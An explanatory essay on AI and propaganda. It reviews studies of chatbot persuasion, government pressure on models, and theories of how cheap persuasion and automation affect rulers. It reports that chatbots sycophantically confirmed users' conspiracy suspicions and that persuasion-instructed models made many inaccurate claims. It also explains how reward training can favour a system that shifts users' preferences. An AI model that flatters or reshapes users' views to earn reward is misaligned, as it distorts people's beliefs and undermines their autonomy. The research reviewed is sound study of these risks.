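The American government has tried to influence language models through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to exclude. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these requirements into contracts.

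The order is much narrower than China's rules because it does not cover what companies sell to the public. It could still affect public models, since a company may prefer to sell everyone the model it has adjusted for the government. The neutrality standard also leaves room for political pressure, because the government decides which views count as ideology when it chooses what to buy. It is unclear how far the order has changed any model's answers.

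Developers can shift a model's politics without any government asking them to. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures, and said the system sometimes "overcompensated" for diversity. In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acknowledged that a change to its chatbot Grok had steered it towards the racial politics of South Africa. The company called the change unauthorised and updated the chatbot.

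Whoever made the change needed only access to the software, not millions of articles or years of broadcasts. Users noticed because Grok kept raising the subject when nobody had asked about it. A change that only made Grok describe one party slightly more favorably when asked would have been much harder to notice.

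## How AI systems can change opinions and preferences

A slanted chatbot helps a ruler only if it changes what its users think or want. Researchers have mostly tested whether chatbots can do this by instructing a language model to persuade people, then comparing their opinions before and after a conversation with it.

### Models instructed to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. People who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, moved 11.8 points further towards the side it argued for than a comparison group that had no such conversation. Talking to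 a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Post-training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, while ten times as much computing power in pretraining was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points. Adding a second model, trained to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade best, made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government or party would therefore not need the largest models to persuade people.

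In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point, though many people worry that models will tailor their arguments to each person. The best instruction was to use facts and evidence, which worked 27% better than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. But with that instruction, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions, possibly because a model that has to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones. The inaccuracy did not seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

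### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in four experiments. The 6,923 participants were not told whether they were chatting with a person or a model. The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

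| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people from the human groups.

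Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and read what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed. Under those limits, the models also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

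The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner got facts wrong. People may check what they hear against what they already believe, as Mercier argues, but few can check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

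Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers found no evidence that those who had talked to the model or to a canvasser gave more than the others.

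*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations. However, the search for studies ended in May 2025, so it covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message. If models are more persuasive because they can supply more claims than a person can, a short message gives them little chance to do so. Results also varied across the seven studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is not a good guide to any particular model or setting.

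### People who are not paid to listen

The participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics for money. In the 2026 experiments they earned about £12 an hour, and the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. An ordinary voter who gets a message from a campaign's chatbot can delete it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that voters must receive a message before they can accept it, and that most experiments with AI measure only acceptance. In one of their own experiments, a chatbot increased support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees by about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher did. More than half of each effect remained after five weeks. The chatbot may have had no advantage over the video because the researchers had told it to listen and build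 rapport. The 2025 British experiments found that a similar approach worked worse than simply asking the chatbot to persuade.

When Chen and colleagues included the cost of finding an audience, they estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded by chatbot, compared with $100 by ordinary methods, but that it could expand the ordinary methods much more easily. Their estimate applies to a campaign that must find people and start the conversation. Many people now take their own questions to a chatbot, and whoever controls it doesn't have to pay for their attention. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of many such conversations add up or each fade like the effect of the first.

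The outcomes are also very different from loyalty to a ruler. Participants mostly rated policies, and many probably had no firm opinion on them. Campaigns in Kalla and Broockman's studies had far more effect on ballot measures than on general elections, so a chatbot that shifts opinions on housing policy by ten points might not raise support for a president everyone already knows.

The ratings also don't show that anyone's wants changed. Much of the change was probably in people's beliefs, since the number of factual claims predicted persuasion so well. None of these experiments gave people accurate facts afterwards to see whether their old opinions returned.

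### A model of people who change

An AI system may also change people's opinions and preferences when nobody has told it to. Developers often train systems to maximise a reward, a number that represents how much people like the results. The mathematics is usually based on the assumption that what people like stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption.

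They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts in steps. At each step t, the world is in some state and the person is in a cognitive state θt, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action at. The world and the person then change, with probabilities that depend on the action. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R, so a person may score the same action differently at different times. Leaving out the state of the world to keep the notation short, a system that counts each reward as the person gives it tries to maximise

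R(θ0, a0) + R(θ1, a1) + R(θ2, a2) + …

In the paper's simplest example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He dislikes them at first and scores them −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them +100. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to disliking them.

One step of conspiracy theories therefore loses 100 points, and a second step recovers them. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and from then on the system scores higher by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist than by leaving him alone. The initial Bob would be horrified. The score for the same three steps depends on which Bob does the judging:

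| Who judges all three steps | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that systems that recommend videos or posts are much like the second row when developers train them on clicks, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to the third row, because raters judge an answer after they have read it. If flattery or a confident tone persuades a rater, the answer gets a higher score, and training makes similar answers more likely, even if nobody intends this.

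They also prove a more general result for cases where the system can permanently move a person from one cognitive state to another. If the person gives higher average rewards in the new state over the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always score best by moving them there. Making the system short-sighted does not solve the problem. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click today but reduces the user's trust later.

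The proof shows what scores well, but it doesn't show that any particular chatbot has learned to change people. The comparison with real training methods also involves simplifications, which the researchers acknowledge.

### Eight ways to define success

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of success for the system as possible remedies and find problems with all of them.

| What the system should maximise | What can go wrong |
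|---|---|
| The person's reward at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Her judgement at the end | What she thought before the system changed her does not count |
| Her judgement at the start | She can't change her mind, or the system pushes her into a life she comes to hate |
| The judgements she would have reached without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them, and unwanted influence is still possible |
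| Her reward at each moment, provided she changes only as she would have without the system | The system can often do little or nothing |
| Her immediate reward only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
| An outcome that every self she might become finds at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option |

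The third definition fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it after he has come to hate it. The last definition protects Bob from conspiracy theories because his original self objects to them. But it would also stop a therapist's chatbot from challenging a patient who is attached to a harmful belief, because the patient's original self would object.

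If an AI system has to please a person, it can shape her judgement of the system. Rules that forbid this also forbid much of what teachers and therapists do. Mathematics alone is not enough to distinguish good influence from bad, because a girl who hates her first reading lessons and loves the later ones produces the same pattern of scores as Bob. Treating the two cases differently requires a view about which influence is legitimate, like those philosophers have proposed for schooling.

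Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose limits on how they may do it. The system would try to improve a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, while staying within those limits. One of them concerns conflict between layers of preference, such as a craving for distraction and a commitment to one's children. If Dt measures that conflict at step t, the system must satisfy

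D0 + γD1 + γ²D2 + … ≤ ε

Here ε is the most total conflict allowed, and γ, which is at most 1, can give later conflict less weight. Suppose γ is 1 and the conflict is 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.4. The total is 0.9, so a limit of 0.8 would rule out what the system did. Another limit requires that the person, judging by her final preferences, does not reject the path that led to them. Further limits are meant to keep her beliefs grounded in evidence and to prevent manipulation.

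The proposal treats beliefs and preferences separately, which Carroll and colleagues do not. It also distinguishes what the software does from how its designers present it, so that people can hold the designers responsible for their part. But Bob, a contented conspiracy theorist, could pass the first two tests, because he may feel no inner conflict and he endorses how he became one. Whether his case is acceptable then depends on the limits on manipulation and false belief, and someone has to define these and decide how strict they should be. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch and have not tested it on real users.

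### Flattery and lost judgement in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. To protect privacy, they had a language model rate the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

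A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would still mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer. Personal subjects were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

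The most common way the chatbot could distort beliefs was by agreeing with people rather than making things up. Some users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. The chatbot told them they were right, and they came back with larger suspicions, which it also confirmed. Others asked what to say to a partner and apparently sent the chatbot's text word for word.

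In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. In 0.018%, they showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some users regretted sending messages the chatbot had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". No user had clearly made a moral judgement that was not her own. This category is the closest to a changed preference, but also the hardest to detect, because someone whose values had changed would have no reason to complain.

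Sharma and colleagues also examined feedback that users had sent in. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, which suggests that users liked them. We would expect this from the argument about Bob, and a developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings would be rewarding it for risky conversations. The share of risky conversations in the feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kind of people who send in feedback may have changed.

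The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what the chatbot caused. A man who believes his colleagues are spying on him may have believed it for years, and might have found encouragement elsewhere. The ratings are also rough. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match.

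Experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that flattery affects people. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends than people who talked to a less flattering one. They were also more willing to use the chatbot again. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) cites further research in which models agreed more with users they had stored information about. So personal information may matter more when a chatbot flatters someone than when it argues with her, where it added less than half a point.

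Flattery mostly strengthens what a person already thinks. A chatbot that tells people they are right about the president will make both those who admire him and those who despise him more certain of their views.

### Many people and few models

When millions of people use the same few models, their writing and opinions might become more alike. The clearest evidence is about writing. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers preferred short stories by writers who had received ideas from a language model, but those stories resembled one another more than stories by unaided writers. Kanwal and Tran cite this kind of result as evidence that AI tools can improve individual work while making the work as a whole less varied. The experiment doesn't show that the writers' tastes had changed. People who ask the same model for a plot will often get similar plots, but they might write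 as differently as before once they stop asking.

Changes that persist when people aren't using the tool would be stronger evidence. According to Grisold and Schneider, researchers have found patterns typical of language models in people's speech as well as their writing. Speech is the better evidence because much of the writing may have come straight from a model, although a speaker could also be reading a script that a model helped write.

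There is less evidence about AI's effect on views. Grisold and Schneider cite work by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which AI tools changed people's opinions on policy issues, sometimes without their noticing. If everyone used a tool with the same slant, it would presumably push them in the same direction. But an experiment on individuals can't show whether a country's opinions converge, since people also argue with their families and read different newspapers.

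Researchers have studied the effect on groups partly by simulation. Grisold and Schneider ran 50,000 simulated group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models simulated both the participants and the chatbot. Each participant rated a statement, read another participant's views and sometimes the chatbot's, and then rated it again, for seven rounds. A chatbot that supported or opposed a participant's view had more influence when it had a profile of that participant. A neutral chatbot had more influence in groups whose members were alike, perhaps because they would otherwise have reinforced one another's views.

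If real groups behaved the same way, a neutral chatbot might make like-minded people less extreme, an effect very different from that of flattery. But the study used language models in place of people, and such models tend to understate the differences between social groups. This is a serious weakness in a study of whether opinions are becoming more alike. Grisold and Schneider offer their results as hypotheses. Testing them would require following real groups for months, with some groups sharing one model, others using several and others using none.

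## Where AI resembles older propaganda and where it differs

The experiments measure how a chatbot affects one person over a few minutes, but not what a ruler could do with chatbots over several years. Writers on the longer-term effects mostly reason from older propaganda. Some argue that AI makes a familiar tool cheaper, while others think it removes a limit that has always protected people from their rulers. Sceptics expect AI's influence to stay small because people have limited attention and trust.

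### If persuasion becomes cheap

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a governing elite that can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite gains H from its preferred policy and pays c(x) to change the minds of a share x of the public. The cost rises faster and faster as x grows, because a whole society is harder to win over than a few people. The elite will pay at most H to change opinion.

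As an invented example, suppose the elite's gain, H, is 1 and the cost of moving a share x of the public, c(x), is 25x². Moving 20% of the public costs 25 × 0.2² = 1, which equals the gain, so any larger shift would cost the elite more than it gains. The elite can bring support for a treaty from 35% to the half it needs, but not from 25%. If AI reduces the cost to 4x², the elite can move 50% of the public before the cost equals the gain, since 4 × 0.5² = 1. That is enough to bring any policy to half support.

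That is an 84% fall in the cost of any given shift. Chen, Kalla and colleagues' estimates for campaign chatbots suggest a fall of only about a quarter to a half. Halving the cost from 25x² to 12.5x² would raise the largest affordable shift from 20 points to about 28.

In the model, an elite with cheap persuasion moves opinion toward an even split rather than unanimous support, because it doesn't know what it will want next year. Suppose 60% of people support a treaty and the elite wants it now, but there is an even chance that it will want to leave next year. If it does nothing and then has to bring support down to 50%, it will pay 0.25, so the expected cost is 0.125. If it spends a little now to reduce support to about 57%, the total expected cost falls to about 0.083 (counting next year's costs the same as this year's). The best starting position is an even split, where the elite can stay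 in the treaty or leave it at no cost.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it keeps opinion there once the split is even. When persuasion is cheaper, the elite also moves opinion on popular policies toward an even split. If 90% of people support the treaty, an elite facing a cost of 25x² will leave opinion alone, but one facing a cost of 4x² will reduce support to about 77%.

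The calculation changes when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. If public opinion is evenly split, the next elite to govern can easily win a majority for its side. The first elite may therefore prefer a majority too large for its rival to overturn.

| Cost of moving a share x | Largest shift worth paying for | Smallest majority safe from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25x² | 20 points | 70% |
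| 12.5x² | 28 points | 78% |
| 4x² | 50 points | 100% |
| 2x² | More than 50 points | None |

Kunievsky calls these safe majorities "semi-locks". They are only partly safe for the elite that builds them, because it may later want the other policy and be stuck with a majority against it. As persuasion gets cheaper, a majority has to be larger to be safe, until no majority is large enough. In the long-run cases that Kunievsky solved by computer, opinion then returns to an even split, because neither elite can stop the other from changing it.

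The single-elite result depends on the elite being unsure what policies it will want. That assumption is reasonable for treaties and taxes, but a president who mainly wants to stay in office wants the same thing every year and gains nothing from having half the public against him. The model also leaves out trust. Shirikov argued that Russian state media can use the trust of Putin's supporters to win acceptance for something new. A ruler whose followers change their minds when he does can reverse his policies without keeping the country divided.

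The model also assumes that only the elite in power can shape opinion and that its messages never backfire, although Nazi radio seems to have done so in tolerant towns. "Polarisation" means only an even split, so a country whose two halves disagree without hostility counts as fully polarised. The model is not based on data, and it assumes that enough money will change people's minds.

### If rulers stop needing people

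Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have served people partly because they needed them. A government funded by taxes on wages loses money when its workers are sick or uneducated. It also needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders, and it risks an uprising if it treats people badly enough. These pressures affect dictators as well as elected governments.

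Their main historical comparison is with states funded mainly by oil revenue. Such a state depends less on its citizens' taxes and can use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. It could share the money out, but people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

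Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Until now an idea has survived only if people kept passing it on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. They admit this protection is weak, since ideologies have led people to commit murder and even genocide. But AI systems can now write stories and arguments, choose which ones people see, and pass them on to other AI systems.

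Their early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instruction could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. However, people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney interesting, so it is a better example of people and AI systems passing on an idea together than of a culture that can continue without people.

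Kulveit and colleagues do not test their argument, which depends on a forecast that AI will replace most human work. Norway also complicates the comparison with oil. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built while a state needs its people may last after it stops needing them.

It is also unclear why such a state would want propaganda. The elite Kunievsky describes spends money on shaping opinion because it needs the support of half the public, while the state that Kulveit and colleagues fear could ignore the public. They cite Paglayan's research on schooling as evidence that states invest in people they depend on, but in her account, rulers built schools largely because rebellion had frightened them. A ruler with nothing to fear from the poor might stop teaching them. Cheap persuasion would therefore matter most while votes and protests could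 still remove him.

Sahoo's short workshop paper *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people may not notice a change in their culture. People know when they have lost a job, but they judge a culture by values they learned from it. If AI systems gradually changed those values, people would feel only that they now wanted different things. Sahoo describes three ways this could happen: AI systems make more of what people read and watch, select more of what reaches them, and replace some of the friends and teachers with whom they work out what they value. He concludes that boycotts and elections would come too late, and proposes citizens' assemblies to set rules for new kinds of AI products before their release.

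This raises the old problem of false consciousness. If both contented and discontented people count as evidence of capture, nothing could count against the claim. Sahoo's definition even includes people's failure to recognise the change. But researchers may still be able to detect a change that the people affected don't notice. Few Brazilian women would have said that a transmitter influenced how many children they had, yet La Ferrara and colleagues could detect its effect.

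One measure Sahoo proposes is the share of people's social time that they spend with other people rather than chatbots. Someone who spends 30 hours a week with friends and 10 with chatbots would score 0.75. This would measure how far chatbots had replaced company, but not whether they had changed anyone's values. His evidence that something similar has already happened is weak. He says that recommendation algorithms on social media have shifted elections, but his sources for this claim are from 2014, too early to cover most of the period he describes.

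### Why sceptics expect less

*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) gives the fullest recent case for doubting that AI will change many votes. Its first argument is that a message has no effect until someone sees it, and voters already see far more political messages than they can take in. In one American campaign, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with hardly any effect. In another study, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

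They also argue that demand for misinformation matters more than its supply. Most people who visit anti-vaccine websites already disliked vaccines. Anyone who wants a false story about an election can find one, and a real photograph with a false caption is usually good enough, so a more realistic fake adds little. Trust in the source also limits the influence of fakes. A shaky phone video that the BBC shares will influence more people than a polished one from a stranger. In a survey published in 2024, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news, and 7% used it for that.

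*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a 2026 preprint, predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits and that most people will go on reading little political news. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the researcher David Rand cautions that a chatbot can persuade only people who choose to talk to it, and he considers it hard to get people to do so.

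This case is strong against the fear that fake videos will decide elections, but weaker against fears about chatbots that people consult every day. The advertising studies concern messages nobody asked for, whereas a user who asks a chatbot about a tax has already given it her attention and presumably trusts it to some extent. Simon and Altay expect that trust to grow as models become more accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also mentions distribution costs as a likely limit, but notes that people tend to find an AI system more convincing the longer and more personally they interact with it.

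Experiments also suggest that chatbots can change people's minds about candidates. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* describes studies around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which short conversations with a chatbot shifted people's preferences between leading candidates by more than video advertisements typically do. But the participants talked to the chatbot because they were in an experiment, so the results don't show whether voters would choose to have such conversations.

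Simon and Altay say their argument is about democracies. They think a flood of false content is a concern when people are very unsure whom to trust and can't control what they see. Many people under a ruler with his own television channels and censors are in that position.

### Intent and cost

Propaganda, in the sense used here, requires a sender with an aim. A ministry that scripts a newspaper article has such an aim, but a chatbot that flatters its users because raters liked flattery may influence them without anyone having wanted it to. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) addresses how we should judge cases where people are misled and no identifiable human intention explains it.

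This makes AI more like Bourdieu's schools than a ministry of information. The teachers he described supported the social order while believing that they were only rewarding merit. AI therefore strengthens the view that institutions can shape wants without a plan, and makes it easier to test, because researchers can retrain a model but not a school system. When Waight and colleagues trained a small model on scripted Chinese news, its answers became more favourable to the government. The companies that collect such text from the web need not intend that result. But nobody has yet traced the influence from a scripted article, through a model, to a change in what readers want.

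The lower cost of producing propaganda with AI affects the older accounts in different ways. It clearly helps with flooding, in which a government publishes so much that people miss unwelcome news. A government that once paid people to write cheerful posts can now generate them for almost nothing, and the posts don't have to persuade anyone as long as they bury news of, for example, a fuel shortage. This supports the view that rulers govern by controlling what people know.

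However, displays of strength should be less convincing when they are cheap. In Huang's theory, a rally frightens people because a weak ruler could not afford to hold it. In the earlier example, deterring protest is worth $5 million to the ruler. If any government could fill social media with realistic supporters for $50,000, weak rulers would do it too, and people who knew this could learn nothing about a ruler's strength from a million admiring posts. To show strength, the ruler would have to go back to things that remain expensive, such as gathering real people in a square. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that software wrote the praise and others that citizens did, then asking how strong they think the government is, but no such test seems to have been published.

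### Tailoring and answering back

Tailoring messages to individuals is older than AI. The people in Lazarsfeld and Katz's account who pass on news to friends and workmates can adapt it to each listener. AI could do this for millions of people at once, but the benefit of tailoring was small in the British experiments. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment in which customised messages did no better than a single basic argument.

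These results count against the fear that a ruler could control people by knowing their weaknesses, but we can learn less from them about messages tailored to agree with people. If audiences largely choose their own propaganda, as sceptics of mass persuasion argue, a chatbot that tells each person what she already believes could suit them better than any television channel. In experiments, flattery has made people surer of themselves in personal quarrels, but we need similar tests about politics, including some that last for months.

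AI's ability to answer objections is a bigger change. A viewer who thinks of an objection to the evening news gets no reply, and may remember the objection longer than the report. Mercier argues that people accept a surprising claim if they hear a good argument for it, and a chatbot can keep supplying arguments until the person runs out of objections. If he is right about how people reason, older propaganda may have had weak effects partly because posters and broadcasts couldn't reply, and AI weakens the case that audiences are hard to persuade.

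The evidence conflicts on whether conversation is more persuasive. In the British experiments, a conversation persuaded people more than a written message did, but in the experiment that Petrova describes, extended conversations worked no better than one argument. That experiment tested ways to moderate people's political views, which may be different from persuading them to support a policy.

A conversation with a chatbot also gives information to whoever runs it. Scott's villagers kept their real opinions of the landlord out of his hearing. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the president is lying has put part of the hidden transcript into a company's records, which the police may be able to read. If users realise this, they may start pretending to support the ruler when they talk to the chatbot, too. The ruler would then learn less, and developers could end up training later models on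 insincere praise.

### Monopoly and disclosure

The sceptics' best evidence comes from countries where people can hear both sides. A ruler who blocks foreign chatbots and regulates domestic ones removes many of the competing views, and he may need to supervise only a few companies instead of hundreds of editors. This favours the theory that rulers keep power by controlling information. But a monopoly over AI may be harder to keep than one over television, because a transmitter is easy to find, while a small model can be copied onto a laptop and used offline. The copied model would still have any slant it learned in training.

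Nobody has compared a population that used one state-approved chatbot for years with a similar population that had a choice. Researchers could adapt the design of the German radio study. If a government blocked foreign chatbots in some provinces before others, they could check whether opinions in the two groups of provinces had been moving in the same way before the block, then compare them afterwards. The difference may be small at first, because many people with a choice may not use it, like the Beijing students who ignored free access to foreign news.

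*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested disclosure more directly. Telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them reduced political persuasion by about half, with no significant effect on their trust in generative AI in general. People seem to have discounted the chatbot's arguments once they suspected a motive, much as the citizens in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model allow for a broadcaster's bias.

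By contrast, many Russian viewers who supported Putin knew that Channel One was not independent and still believed it. They had watched state channels for years and felt that the news was on their side, while the people in the chatbot experiments had no such attachment. If users come to feel the same way about a chatbot, a warning may have as little effect. The experiments also used issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so we don't know how well a warning works against plain falsehoods, or whether it makes people reject accurate information too.

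A general warning, such as a label saying "AI wrote this," also wouldn't help users identify the government behind a phrase. Readers of a state newspaper can see its name, but when a chatbot has learned a phrase from a scripted article, its users aren't told, and its developers may not know either.

### Staff who can refuse

Older propaganda needed many people to carry it out, and those people had opinions of their own. Several of Globo's writers in Brazil, for example, used their soap operas to spread values the military government had not asked for. A teacher can skip a chapter, and a printer can leak a list of banned words. AI systems could do much of this work without them. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about police and soldiers, whose ability to refuse orders has limited what governments can do to crowds.

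Replacing journalists with AI would help an informational autocrat most. In Guriev and Treisman's theory, an incompetent ruler has to bribe or silence everyone who knows the truth and could tell the public. A newsroom of fifty journalists has fifty such people, while one that runs mostly on software might have five. The ruler would still have to worry about the engineers, and a model may refuse some requests. But those refusals largely reflect the developers' choices, so a government that controls the developers can have the model changed.

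A ruler who relies on display has less to gain from replacing people with AI, because the people who carry out the propaganda are also a large part of its audience. The officer in Wedeen's story ordered soldiers to invent dreams about the leader to see whether they would do it. A machine could produce more and better dreams, but they would not show whether the soldiers would obey.

There is hardly any direct evidence on how much staff resistance has limited propaganda, let alone on what happens without that resistance. Historians can find announcers and teachers who refused to deliver a message, but those who quietly softened one left fewer traces.

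### Parades and private chats

A chatbot can change many private opinions without creating common knowledge. Someone at a parade can see thousands of other people cheering and knows that they can see her. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about the president learns only its answer. A million other people may get the same answer that evening without knowing about one another.

This is older propaganda's clearest remaining advantage over AI, and it supports the view that displays do something persuasion can't. It may also explain why a ruler with effective chatbots would still hold parades. The comparison between leaflets and radio in Brazil and Mexico also supports this view, though radio may have worked better there for other reasons.

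The difference could shrink if everyone came to use the same few systems and knew that everyone else did. People would then expect their neighbours to have heard roughly the same account of an election or a riot. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes AI agents as a new "coordinating substrate" in social life, meaning something that brings people's actions and thinking into step. Personalised answers would work against this, because a user who knows that her chatbot adapts to her can't assume that her neighbour heard the same thing. A ruler may therefore have to choose between tailoring a message to each person and sending one that everyone knows everyone else has heard.

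A private chat could still affect protest by changing how many others people expect to join in. In Kuran's model, a woman with a threshold of 20% will protest if she expects at least that share of people to take part. If she asks a chatbot how many are likely to turn out and believes the answer, she will stay at home if it is 5% and go if it is 30%. A ruler who controls the answer could therefore keep her at home without winning her support, because she can't easily check the number.

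An experiment could separate the effect of common knowledge from that of changed private opinions. Researchers could give everyone in several towns the same chatbot answer about a local official, and in half of the towns also announce publicly that everyone had received it. If people in the towns with the announcement were more willing to sign a petition but had the same private opinions of the official, common knowledge would be the likely reason. Researchers studying AI persuasion have so far mostly asked people individually what they think.
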